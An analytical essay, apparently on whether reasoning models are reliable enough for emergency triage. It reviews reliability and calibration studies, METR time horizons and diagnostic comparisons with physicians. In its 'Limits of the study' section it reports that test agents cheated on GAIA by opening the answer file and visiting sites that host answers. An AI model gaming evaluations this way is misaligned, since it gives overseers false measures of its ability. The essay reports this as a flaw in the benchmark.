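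The damage appears to come from the choice of rewards and problems, since changing them repairs much of it. Song and colleagues restored much of the lost refusal by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty from the reward, (1 − q)² if the answer was correct and q² if it was wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, while one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

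In figures OpenAI published alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, two reasoning models differed widely on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, while its share of correct answers was only two points lower, at 22%. GPT-5-thinking-mini is apparently closely related to the model behind ChatGPT Health. Its higher abstention rate on obscure facts is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about medical decisions, because a model can get every fact in a case right and still misjudge the urgency.

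### Do harder problems vouch for easier ones?

Many people will find it natural to trust a model with triage because it can do research mathematics. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Reasoning models solve mathematics problems that are extremely hard for people.
2. Triage is easier for people than those problems.
3. What is easier for people is easier for models.
4. A model that can solve a hard problem will dependably solve an easier one.
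5. So a reasoning model can be trusted with triage.

The claim about mathematics is true, even if the October manuscripts turn out to contain many more errors. The claim that triage is easier for people is true in the sense that far more people can learn triage than can settle an Erdős conjecture. But triage is still hard to get right 99 times in 100. Trained nurses in the Kaiser study put 34% of critically ill patients at level 3 or below.

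The weakest step is the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for models. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes asking his first-year students to prove that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor other than 1. GPT-5-Instant, the fast version of a 2025 model, started from a useful idea, that neighbouring numbers never share a factor, and sorted the numbers into neighbouring pairs with one left over. It then either left out the remaining number or claimed that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one, which is false for 9 and 6. Vatter never saw it finish the proof in dozens of tries, yet the same model gave a sound outline of a result about prime numbers that takes years of study to reach.

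GPT-5-Instant is not a reasoning model, and the reasoning version did better. The summaries of its thinking showed Vatter that it began with the same flawed proof, found the flaw, failed to repair it and started again, usually reaching a correct proof within a couple of minutes. This favours reasoning models because it shows that they can check some of their own work. But a model can catch only the errors it recognises, so rereading its own argument won't help if it lacks the knowledge to interpret the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide.

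Some mathematics is also hard for people for reasons that have little to do with triage. Scientific American describes a result by Astra whose main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and credits the model's patience in combining them. A short message from a patient gives a model little to piece together. Triage is hard because information is incomplete and because it requires weighing a small chance of disaster against a wasted trip.

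Human difficulty does predict model difficulty to some extent, at least within one subject. At the 2025 olympiad, both companies' models solved the five easier problems and failed the hardest, which was also the usual pattern among the best students. A model that has improved this much at mathematics has probably also improved at reading blood tests, and its mathematical record is a reason to expect better triage from it than from an older model.

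Even if triage is easier for models too, a model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time. Astra proved conjecture 548 in only one of three attempts, but one proof is enough because mathematicians can keep using it. A triage service that gave the right answer in only one of three emergencies would be dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so greater capability doesn't guarantee that a model will be dependable.

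## Capability and reliability across two years of models

Language models became much more accurate between early 2024 and mid-2026. To see whether they also became more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the same tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, so the study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which came later.

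Each model worked as an agent, able to use tools such as a web browser or a database and take many steps on its own. The Princeton group tested the models on two sets of tasks, neither of them medical. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code, and people usually get them right more than 90% of the time. In the airline part of *τ-bench*, the agent changes bookings and pays refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

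Every model attempted every task five times with nothing changed. The researchers then made things harder or asked for more:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with typos and endings such as "latest census pls".
- Each use of a tool had a 20% chance of running into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Data arrived in a different format, so that 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and the names of fields changed.
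- After finishing a task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the records and flagged broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

### Why identical runs differ

Results varied between identical runs even for models whose randomness the researchers could set to zero. One cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1.

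A language model does a very large number of additions for each word. Their order depends on how the chips schedule the work and how many other requests the server handles in the same batch. A different order changes the totals slightly, which matters only when two words are almost equally likely. But once the model picks a different word in one run, the rest of the text builds on that word, so two runs of the same prompt can end with different answers.

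A reasoning model writes a lot before it answers, which gives its runs more chances to diverge. Agents tested on GAIA also use live web pages that can change between runs, and the simulated customer in *τ-bench* is a language model that may phrase things differently each time. A triage model that answers a single message has neither of these two additional sources of variation, so it may well be more consistent than these agents.

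### How the scores work

Outcome consistency is the average, over T tasks, of the formula for a single task:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here pₜ is the share of the five runs that succeeded on task t. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

The first version of the study gave that task a consistency score of zero. It divided the sample variance by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from one. But sample variance divides by K − 1 rather than by the number of runs K, so whenever pass-or-fail runs disagree, the ratio is K/(K − 1), or 1.25 for five runs. That made the score negative, and the program replaced negative scores with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored no better than one with three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* credits four readers with spotting the mistake. Consistency figures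 from the early preprint aren't comparable with the current ones.

The corrected score tends to be slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs, a chance imbalance between successes and failures raises its expected score to 0.2. For a true consistency of C, the expected score from five runs is too high by (1 − C)/5.

The other three scores use the model's stated confidence. Let cᵢ be the confidence in run i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed.

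- **Calibration error** sorts the N runs into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap in each group between confidence and success: Σ (n_b/N) × |average y in group b − average c in group b|, where n_b is the number of runs in group b.
- **Discrimination** takes every pair made of one success and one failure, and gives the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
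- **The Brier score** is the average squared distance between confidence and result: (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)². It penalises both bad calibration and bad discrimination.

Suppose a model does four tasks with confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and succeeds on the first and third. If all four fall into one group, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 50%, so the calibration error is 0.25. Discrimination is 0.75, because the model was more confident in the success than in the failure in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.36)/4, or 0.275. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better on all three measures.

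The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (the reversed Brier score) and robustness. Consistency also includes whether an agent took the same steps and spent similar amounts of time and money on each run, which matters little to patients, though it does matter to a company paying for the agent.

### What improved and what did not

The group's main conclusion is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even as accuracy rose. It improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely at all on GAIA. The components of reliability also changed at different rates.

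Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in the Claude models. Agents also broke rules less often. Averaged over both benchmarks, the share of tasks completed without a violation ranged from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Most models, old and new, handled broken tools well.

Rewording requests caused more trouble than broken tools, especially on GAIA. The airline task allows only a few actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often still takes the right one. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

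Outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination generally rose on *τ-bench* but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent got 79.2% of the tasks right but scored only 0.57 for discrimination, while an agent that got 25.7% right scored 0.76.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. That may be true, but some weak models are consistent simply because they fail most tasks. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the tasks and tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84.

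Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. They were not significantly better at predicting their own success on GAIA or at repeating their results on *τ-bench*. The *τ-bench* result is discouraging for triage, which is more like the rule-bound customer service tested by *τ-bench* than the open-ended research tested by GAIA.

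### How much of this is accuracy in disguise

Comparing two OpenAI models released four months apart makes the scores easier to interpret. The figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The study doesn't class either model, as tested here, as a reasoning model.

| Score on *τ-bench* | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
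| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Tasks without a violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

With only 26 tasks, the 19-point rise in accuracy amounts to about five more tasks, so small differences here mean little.

From a customer's perspective, GPT-5.5 was much more dependable than GPT-5.2, even though consistency barely changed. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed (pass^2) rose from 54% to 74%. This is the accuracy minus half the chance that the two runs disagree. With five runs per task, the chance of disagreement is (1 − C)/2 × 5/4, where C is the consistency score, which gives 13% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for GPT-5.5. The consistency score doesn't reflect most of the improvement because a task that fails all five runs scores as highly as one that succeeds in all five.

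Much of the improvement in calibration also comes from higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues report that every model was overconfident on *τ-bench*. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence would then be about 87.5% for GPT-5.2 and 90.5% for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's calibration improved because it was right more often, not because it was less confident. This seems to conflict with the study's claim that all four dimensions of reliability are independent of capability.

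The perfect score for rewording also does not establish invariance, which requires the answer to each case to stay the same. The study divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by ordinary accuracy and caps the result at 1, so the score would still be 1 if rewording made three correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct. If a typo worsens the advice for one patient, better advice for another does not make up for it.

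The study describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's few violations on *τ-bench* were, on average, slightly worse than medium. Its severity score was 0.40, meaning an average weight of 0.60 per violation. A medium violation weighs 0.5 and a high one weighs 1.

Across the 15 agents in Princeton's table, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, and the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. Reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability had less room to rise because even the least accurate agent scored the maximum of 1.00 for coping with faults. Compared with that agent, the most reliable one made 70% fewer errors, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score was 58% smaller. By this measure, reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less than it appears to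 on a chart.

The GAIA results are still the better evidence for the pessimistic view. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on *τ-bench*. If one model's consistency can differ that much between two kinds of office work, neither score is a good predictor of its consistency in triage.

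### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover few of the tasks that agents do. They tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold could change the results. A language model judged the violations, and such judges make mistakes. Running the models with as little randomness as possible may also make them seem more reliable than they are in practice, because developers sometimes increase randomness to get the best accuracy.

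The Princeton group also found that its agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, and folder names revealed which test it was taking. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosts the answers. The researchers fixed the first two problems and blocked the common websites for the final version. Cheating can inflate measured reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that copies the right answer every time looks perfectly consistent.

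Errors in the answer key also distort the scores. When the group included the 24 flawed airline tasks, the models looked worse calibrated, because a model that solves a task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. A disputed reference answer in a triage test would have the same effect.

The group answers the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway by saying that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, so models will stay well short of perfection on them. This argument is good for benchmarks but weaker for jobs, because applying an airline's refund policy or treating a severe asthma attack doesn't get harder when a new model comes out. Accuracy on a fixed job can keep rising, and the rise from 54% to 74% on *τ-bench* shows dependable success rising with it, so the important question is how long that takes.

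### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has data that bear on this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers proposed measuring capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they aren't medical either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

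1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. An AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

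A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. Asking for success four times in five instead of every other time therefore cuts the manageable task length by a factor of more than five. METR finds that the two horizons have grown along very similar trends.

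Neither horizon measures repeatability. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the tasks. With an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in six attempts on 98% of them, and all six times on fewer than 2%. An 80% horizon is best understood as a stricter measure of capability, because a model could reach it by always completing four-fifths of the tasks and always failing the rest.

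### Does reliability arrive late?

Estimates from METR (2026) suggest a more hopeful reading of the Princeton results, in which reliability follows capability with a delay. On this reading, later models usually succeed at tasks that earlier models completed only half the time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours, close to the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview. METR first published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 and added Mythos Preview nine months later. In that time, the success rate on software tasks of around three hours rose from roughly 50% to roughly 80%.

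Mythos's 50% time horizon is at least 5.3 times its 80% horizon, a gap of at least 2.4 doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach the current 50% horizon in about ten months.

Reliability should also matter more on longer tasks. If an agent cannot recover from a mistake and has the same chance of success at every step, it needs a 99.3% success rate per step to have a 50% chance of finishing a 100-step task. For a 200-step task it needs 99.65%, which means halving the failure rate per step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

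These figures are uncertain. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and about 3.5 hours on a larger set. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is slightly below or slightly above GPT-5's 50% horizon, depending on which version of the figures is used. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which affects Mythos Preview's 50% figure more than its 80% figure. The delay could be a few months longer or shorter than nine months, but these problems are too small to account for all of it.

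A bigger problem is that an 80% success rate is a low standard for emergency medicine. Doctors debate whether missing 1% or 2% of cardiac events among the patients they send home is tolerable, and no one would accept an emergency line that was wrong one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

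An extrapolated 99% horizon is uncertain because it depends on the assumptions used. If the curve keeps its shape, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is at most about four minutes. If the model instead fails at a constant rate per minute of task length, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Under the first assumption, the horizon must double about eight times for models to go from 50% to 99% on the same tasks, which would take 32 months at four months per doubling. If progress continues at that rate, models would reach 99% in the spring of 2028 on the tasks that GPT-5 completed half the time. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them.

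Task length is also a poor guide to how hard triage is. A nurse can triage a patient in a few minutes, so if only length mattered, current models would do it almost perfectly. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Triage is messy in this sense. The delay argument is a reason to expect models to improve on a given triage test, but it can't be used to predict when they will be dependable enough.

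### Random errors and long reasoning

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic, asks how the mixture of random and consistent errors changes as models become more capable and tasks more complex. It splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to choose inconsistently. In the study, "error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance. If a model tells the asthma patient in all five runs to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the error is all bias. If it instead gives the correct answer with probability p, and answers are scored only as right or wrong, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the error rate. When p is 0.6, bias² is 0.16 and variance is 0.24, so 60% of the error is due to variance.

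Models' errors became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning, but giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors less incoherent. These findings are compatible because a model tends to reason for longer when it is struggling, so long reasoning can accompany incoherent errors without causing them. A larger budget, meanwhile, lets a model correct some of its mistakes. For developers, an unusually long chain of thought is therefore a possible warning sign on a particular case, but not a reason to limit reasoning on every case.

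The same split applies to the two OpenAI models on *τ-bench*. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the error rate fell from 39.7% to 20.5%. After allowing for the small number of runs, the consistent part fell from about 33 percentage points to 15, and the random part from 6.4 to 5.3. The random share of the errors therefore rose from 16% to 26%. Twenty-six tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the increase fits the idea behind the Anthropic study's title, that more intelligent systems behave less coherently.

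The Anthropic study also found that combining several attempts made errors less incoherent. An airline agent can't do this when paying a refund, but a triage service could combine several answers before showing the patient anything. Even for GPT-5.5, though, about three-quarters of the error was consistent across attempts, and combining answers does not remove that part.

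## A reasoning model and physicians on real emergency records

The strongest evidence that reasoning models' ability carries over to emergency medicine comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared two physicians' diagnoses from real emergency records with those of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. The final version came out in *Science* on 30 April 2026, without "Superhuman" in the title.

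Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got better, then worse. The medical team suspected that the drugs weren't working. The model identified the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as the likely explanation, and it was right.

### How the emergency test worked

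The researchers randomly chose 80 patients who came to the emergency department during a two-week period and then went on to a general medical ward or intensive care. They couldn't retrieve one record, and the published analysis covers 76 patients. For each patient they copied text from the electronic record at three stages:

- At triage, the text gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and means of arrival. It also included the nurse's note, a presumptive diagnosis and the urgency level that the nurse had chosen.
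- After the emergency physician's assessment, it gave the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's own reasoning.
- On admission, it gave the ward team's history and examination, with their assessment and plan.

GPT-4o, o1 and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) in internal medicine each read the same text and listed the possible diagnoses at each stage. Software then put every list into the same format, spelling out abbreviations and keeping only the first five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 reformatted lists with the originals and found one error.

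Two other internists had already read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, to determine the true diagnosis. They graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. A 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. When the researchers asked them to guess the source of each list, both graders answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. One of them seems to have guessed correctly in about nine out of ten of the remaining cases, so the blinding was good but not perfect.

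### The result at each stage

The triage and admission figures below are the published ones, as quoted in allenlimd's critical letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. The middle row comes from the preprint, which included 79 patients.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
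| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded on 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of Physician 1, and allenlimd notes that this gap is not statistically significant.

o1's lead at triage is also uncertain. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives a 95% range of −4 to +27 percentage points for its lead over Physician 1 and +2 to +33 over Physician 2. Comparing the answers patient by patient would probably narrow both ranges. o1 was ahead of both physicians at every stage, which is some reassurance, but the stages are not independent evidence because they involved the same patients.

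According to allenlimd, the gap shrinks because the model's advantage is greatest when information is sparse. A simpler possible explanation is that by the time of admission, the text contained the treating doctors' assessment, which usually names a diagnosis that all the readers could adopt. The triage figure is therefore the best guide to what the model could work out for itself, though even at triage it was given the presumptive diagnosis.

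### A correct diagnosis is not a triage decision

The score measures whether the five diagnoses included the right one, or one very close to it, not whether the patient went to the right place in time. The model never had to choose an urgency level, because the text already included the nurse's choice. Since the hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, the test could not show whether the model would send a sick person home or alarm a healthy one. ChatGPT Health recognised diabetic ketoacidosis but told the patient to wait a day or two, an answer that would have passed under this scoring.

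Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point, writing that emergency decisions often centre on triage, disposition and immediate treatment, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. A nurse who suspects a torn aorta will put the patient at level 2, so allenlimd goes too far in saying that no clinical decision depends on the triage list alone. But whether o1's extra correct diagnoses would have sped up anyone's care depends on which diagnoses they were, and the score doesn't show this because it counts a torn aorta and a mild infection equally.

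The emergency experiment also did not measure repeatability. The preprint reports 948 answers (79 patients × 3 stages × 4 sources), so o1 answered only once per patient at each stage. Given its 67% score at triage, two runs might never disagree, or might disagree on up to 44% of patients.

### The other five experiments

The remaining experiments used o1-preview, an earlier version of the model. Some press coverage mixes the two up, including Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, which credits o1-preview with the emergency result. These are the preprint's figures:

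| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 143 | 78.3% | GPT-4 had 72.9% on 70 of them, where o1-preview had 88.6% |
| Writing up clinical reasoning | 20, in four parts | 78 of 80 perfect scores | Attending physicians had 28 of 80 |
| Managing patients | 5 | median score 86% | Physicians 34% |
| Diagnosing cases never made public | 6 | median score 97% | Physicians 74%, not a significant difference |
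| Estimating probabilities | 5 | often closer than clinicians | 553 clinicians |

The management result, 89% in the published version, is the most quoted and one of the weakest. As allenlimd notes, the scoring mostly adds points for each sensible step and rarely subtracts any, so it rewards long answers. The scoring of test choices in the published cases had the same problem. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and graders still rated the plan "helpful". Peter Brodeur himself warns in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

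All five experiments also took their physician scores from earlier studies, which used different graders. The emergency experiment avoids this problem. Its limit of five diagnoses reduces the advantage of long lists but doesn't remove it, because a physician who listed only two diagnoses had fewer chances to be right.

The study's closest measure of bounded harm was the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed, meaning the dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider from the start. Across 18 of the written cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than physicians or GPT-4. In about a quarter of the cases, it listed 62% or fewer.

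Only the probability experiment shows how much the model's answers varied, because the researchers ran each question 100 times. One question asked how likely a patient was to have cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) before any test. The reference range was 1 to 4.4%. At least a quarter of o1-preview's answers were 2% or lower, and at least half were 5% or higher. If a missed case is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending someone to hospital is about 3.2%, so the advice would have depended on the run.

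In that case, o1-preview's median estimate rose to 10.9% after a positive stress test, within the reference range of 2 to 11%, while clinicians estimated 70%. But for a urinary infection, it estimated 90% after a positive test, far above the reference maximum of 8.3%.

### Objections and replies

Both comparison physicians were internists. An emergency physician might have done better at triage, where the first job is to look for conditions that could soon kill the patient. Using internists is defensible for this study's task, because every patient went on to a medical ward or intensive care, and internists diagnose such patients every day. A bigger weakness is that there were only two of them. At admission, their scores differed by nine points, three times the gap between o1 and the better physician.

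*Science* and other journals have published several comparisons of this kind. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only tests make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf". The part of this objection that concerns tidy written vignettes doesn't apply to the emergency experiment, which used the records as they stood. But people who had seen and examined the patient still wrote the notes. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study and one of its two graders, largely accepts this. Interviewed by Narang (2026) for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he described the models as very good at combining information that a physician has gathered, but not at all good at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining a patient or hearing hesitation in their voice.

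The sample also covers only two weeks at one hospital, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that performance could differ elsewhere or with other kinds of patients. Rodman told Michigan Public that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

By the time *Science* published the study, o1 was well out of date, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The model's age hardly weakens the main finding, because newer models will probably do at least as well on the same task.

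The retrospective design is a more serious limitation, because the model's answers did not affect any patient's care. In reply, Rodman defends a narrower claim, that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and is not just an artefact of vignettes. He doesn't claim that deploying a model would help patients. He and his colleagues want prospective trials, which follow patients while their clinicians use the system, and Narang lists safety, efficiency and cost among the things to monitor. Rodman thinks the most obvious use is as an early warning that a doctor may be going in the wrong direction.

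### ER-Reason and the steps of an emergency visit

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests models on decisions that Brodeur and colleagues left out. It uses 25,174 notes on 3,437 emergency patients at a large academic hospital. The current version tests eight models on choosing the urgency level, the final diagnosis and the disposition. Rodman co-authored both studies.

Seven of the eight models matched the urgency level in the record for 60 to 63% of patients. This doesn't clearly show whether they triage well or poorly. The recorded level is the hospital's own triage, and by the Kaiser study's criteria about a third of nurses' levels were wrong. Nurses at Kaiser also put 61% of patients at level 3, so a program that always answered "3" would do about as well with that mix of patients. The patients in *ER-Reason* were probably sicker, which would lower that program's score.

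The evidence on disposition is clearer. Mehandru and colleagues compared the models on urgent patients whom the hospital admitted and less urgent patients whom it discharged. They describe their measure in two ways, both of which include sending the patient to the right place.

| Model | Urgent, admitted (2,258 patients) | Less urgent, discharged (1,027 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.4% | 37.0% |
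| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 80.3% | 51.7% |

The other models also did much better on the urgent group, which Mehandru and colleagues interpret as systematic over-triage. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was more willing to send people home than the version without extended reasoning. It made about 151 fewer errors on the less urgent patients and about 161 more on the urgent ones. If these errors were mainly wrong dispositions, the version without extended reasoning was better for anyone who thinks a missed admission is at least as bad as an unnecessary one.

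*ER-Reason* also directly tests responsiveness. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases based on real records, each with three to five possible diagnoses and evidence revealed one piece at a time. After each piece, the model rated how it changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which disagreements count more the further apart the two ratings are. Mistaking +2 for −2 counts four times as much as mistaking +2 for +1.

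GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.676, so the extra reasoning made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses significantly worse with extended reasoning than without it. The physicians' ratings are an imperfect standard, since two physicians working independently gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The graders in the Boston emergency experiment similarly agreed exactly on only 54% of lists before discussing them.

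When Mehandru and colleagues added a physician's explanation of each piece of evidence, GPT-5.2 Thinking's score rose to 0.796. They suggest that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to apply it as evidence arrives. The researchers concede that the explanations may also have revealed part of the answer. One explanation states that a blood clot in the lungs is the least likely diagnosis.

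Accuracy fell as the cases went on, which may be because cases with more steps were harder. Mehandru and colleagues think that early mistakes probably carried over into later steps, but another of their results counts against this. Seven of the eight models picked the right diagnosis less often when they received all the evidence at once, so that no earlier mistakes could carry over, than when they worked step by step.

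### Which stages models fail

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 textbook cases, asking them to list possible diagnoses, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. The failure rate for listing possible diagnoses often exceeded 80%. But every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early.

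The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. Each question had several options, and an answer counted as a failure unless the model chose every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model classifies each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). On the study's ordinary accuracy measure, Claude 4.5 Opus scored just five points lower on listing diagnoses than on choosing tests.

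Reasoning models did better than the others, with 0.76 against 0.67 on the study's overall score. To calculate this score, the researchers plot accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and measure the area enclosed:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁)/5

If accuracy is the same in all five areas, this is accuracy squared, so the two scores correspond to accuracies of roughly 87% and 82%. The comparison may understate what reasoning can do, because the researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off. No physicians took the test. The cases are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

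Rao and colleagues ran every case three times, and each model's average barely changed. This is weaker evidence of repeatability than it seems, because the average covers about 258 questions and could stay almost the same even if individual answers changed between runs.

### What the three studies agree on

Much of the apparent conflict over diagnosis comes from what each study accepted as correct.

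| Study | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | The final diagnosis in a textbook case | over 90%, all models |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A close match anywhere in a list of five, at admission | 81.6%, o1 |
| Mehandru and colleagues | The right choice from a short list, after the last piece of evidence | 70.1%, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Mehandru and colleagues | The right one of 530 diagnostic categories | 45.1%, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
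| Mehandru and colleagues | The exact billing code | 39.9%, GPT-5.2 Thinking |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of scoring because the patients and models differ, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's results alone range from 40% to 70%. The billing-code figure is a strict measure of medical skill, because a model can identify the disease and still choose the wrong code.

The Brodeur and Rao studies have compatible findings about the early stages of a case. Brodeur and colleagues found the model's biggest lead over physicians at this point, while Rao and colleagues, who had no physicians for comparison, found its worst failures. In Brodeur's study, o1 also did worse early on, scoring 67% compared with 82% by admission, but the physicians' early scores were even lower.

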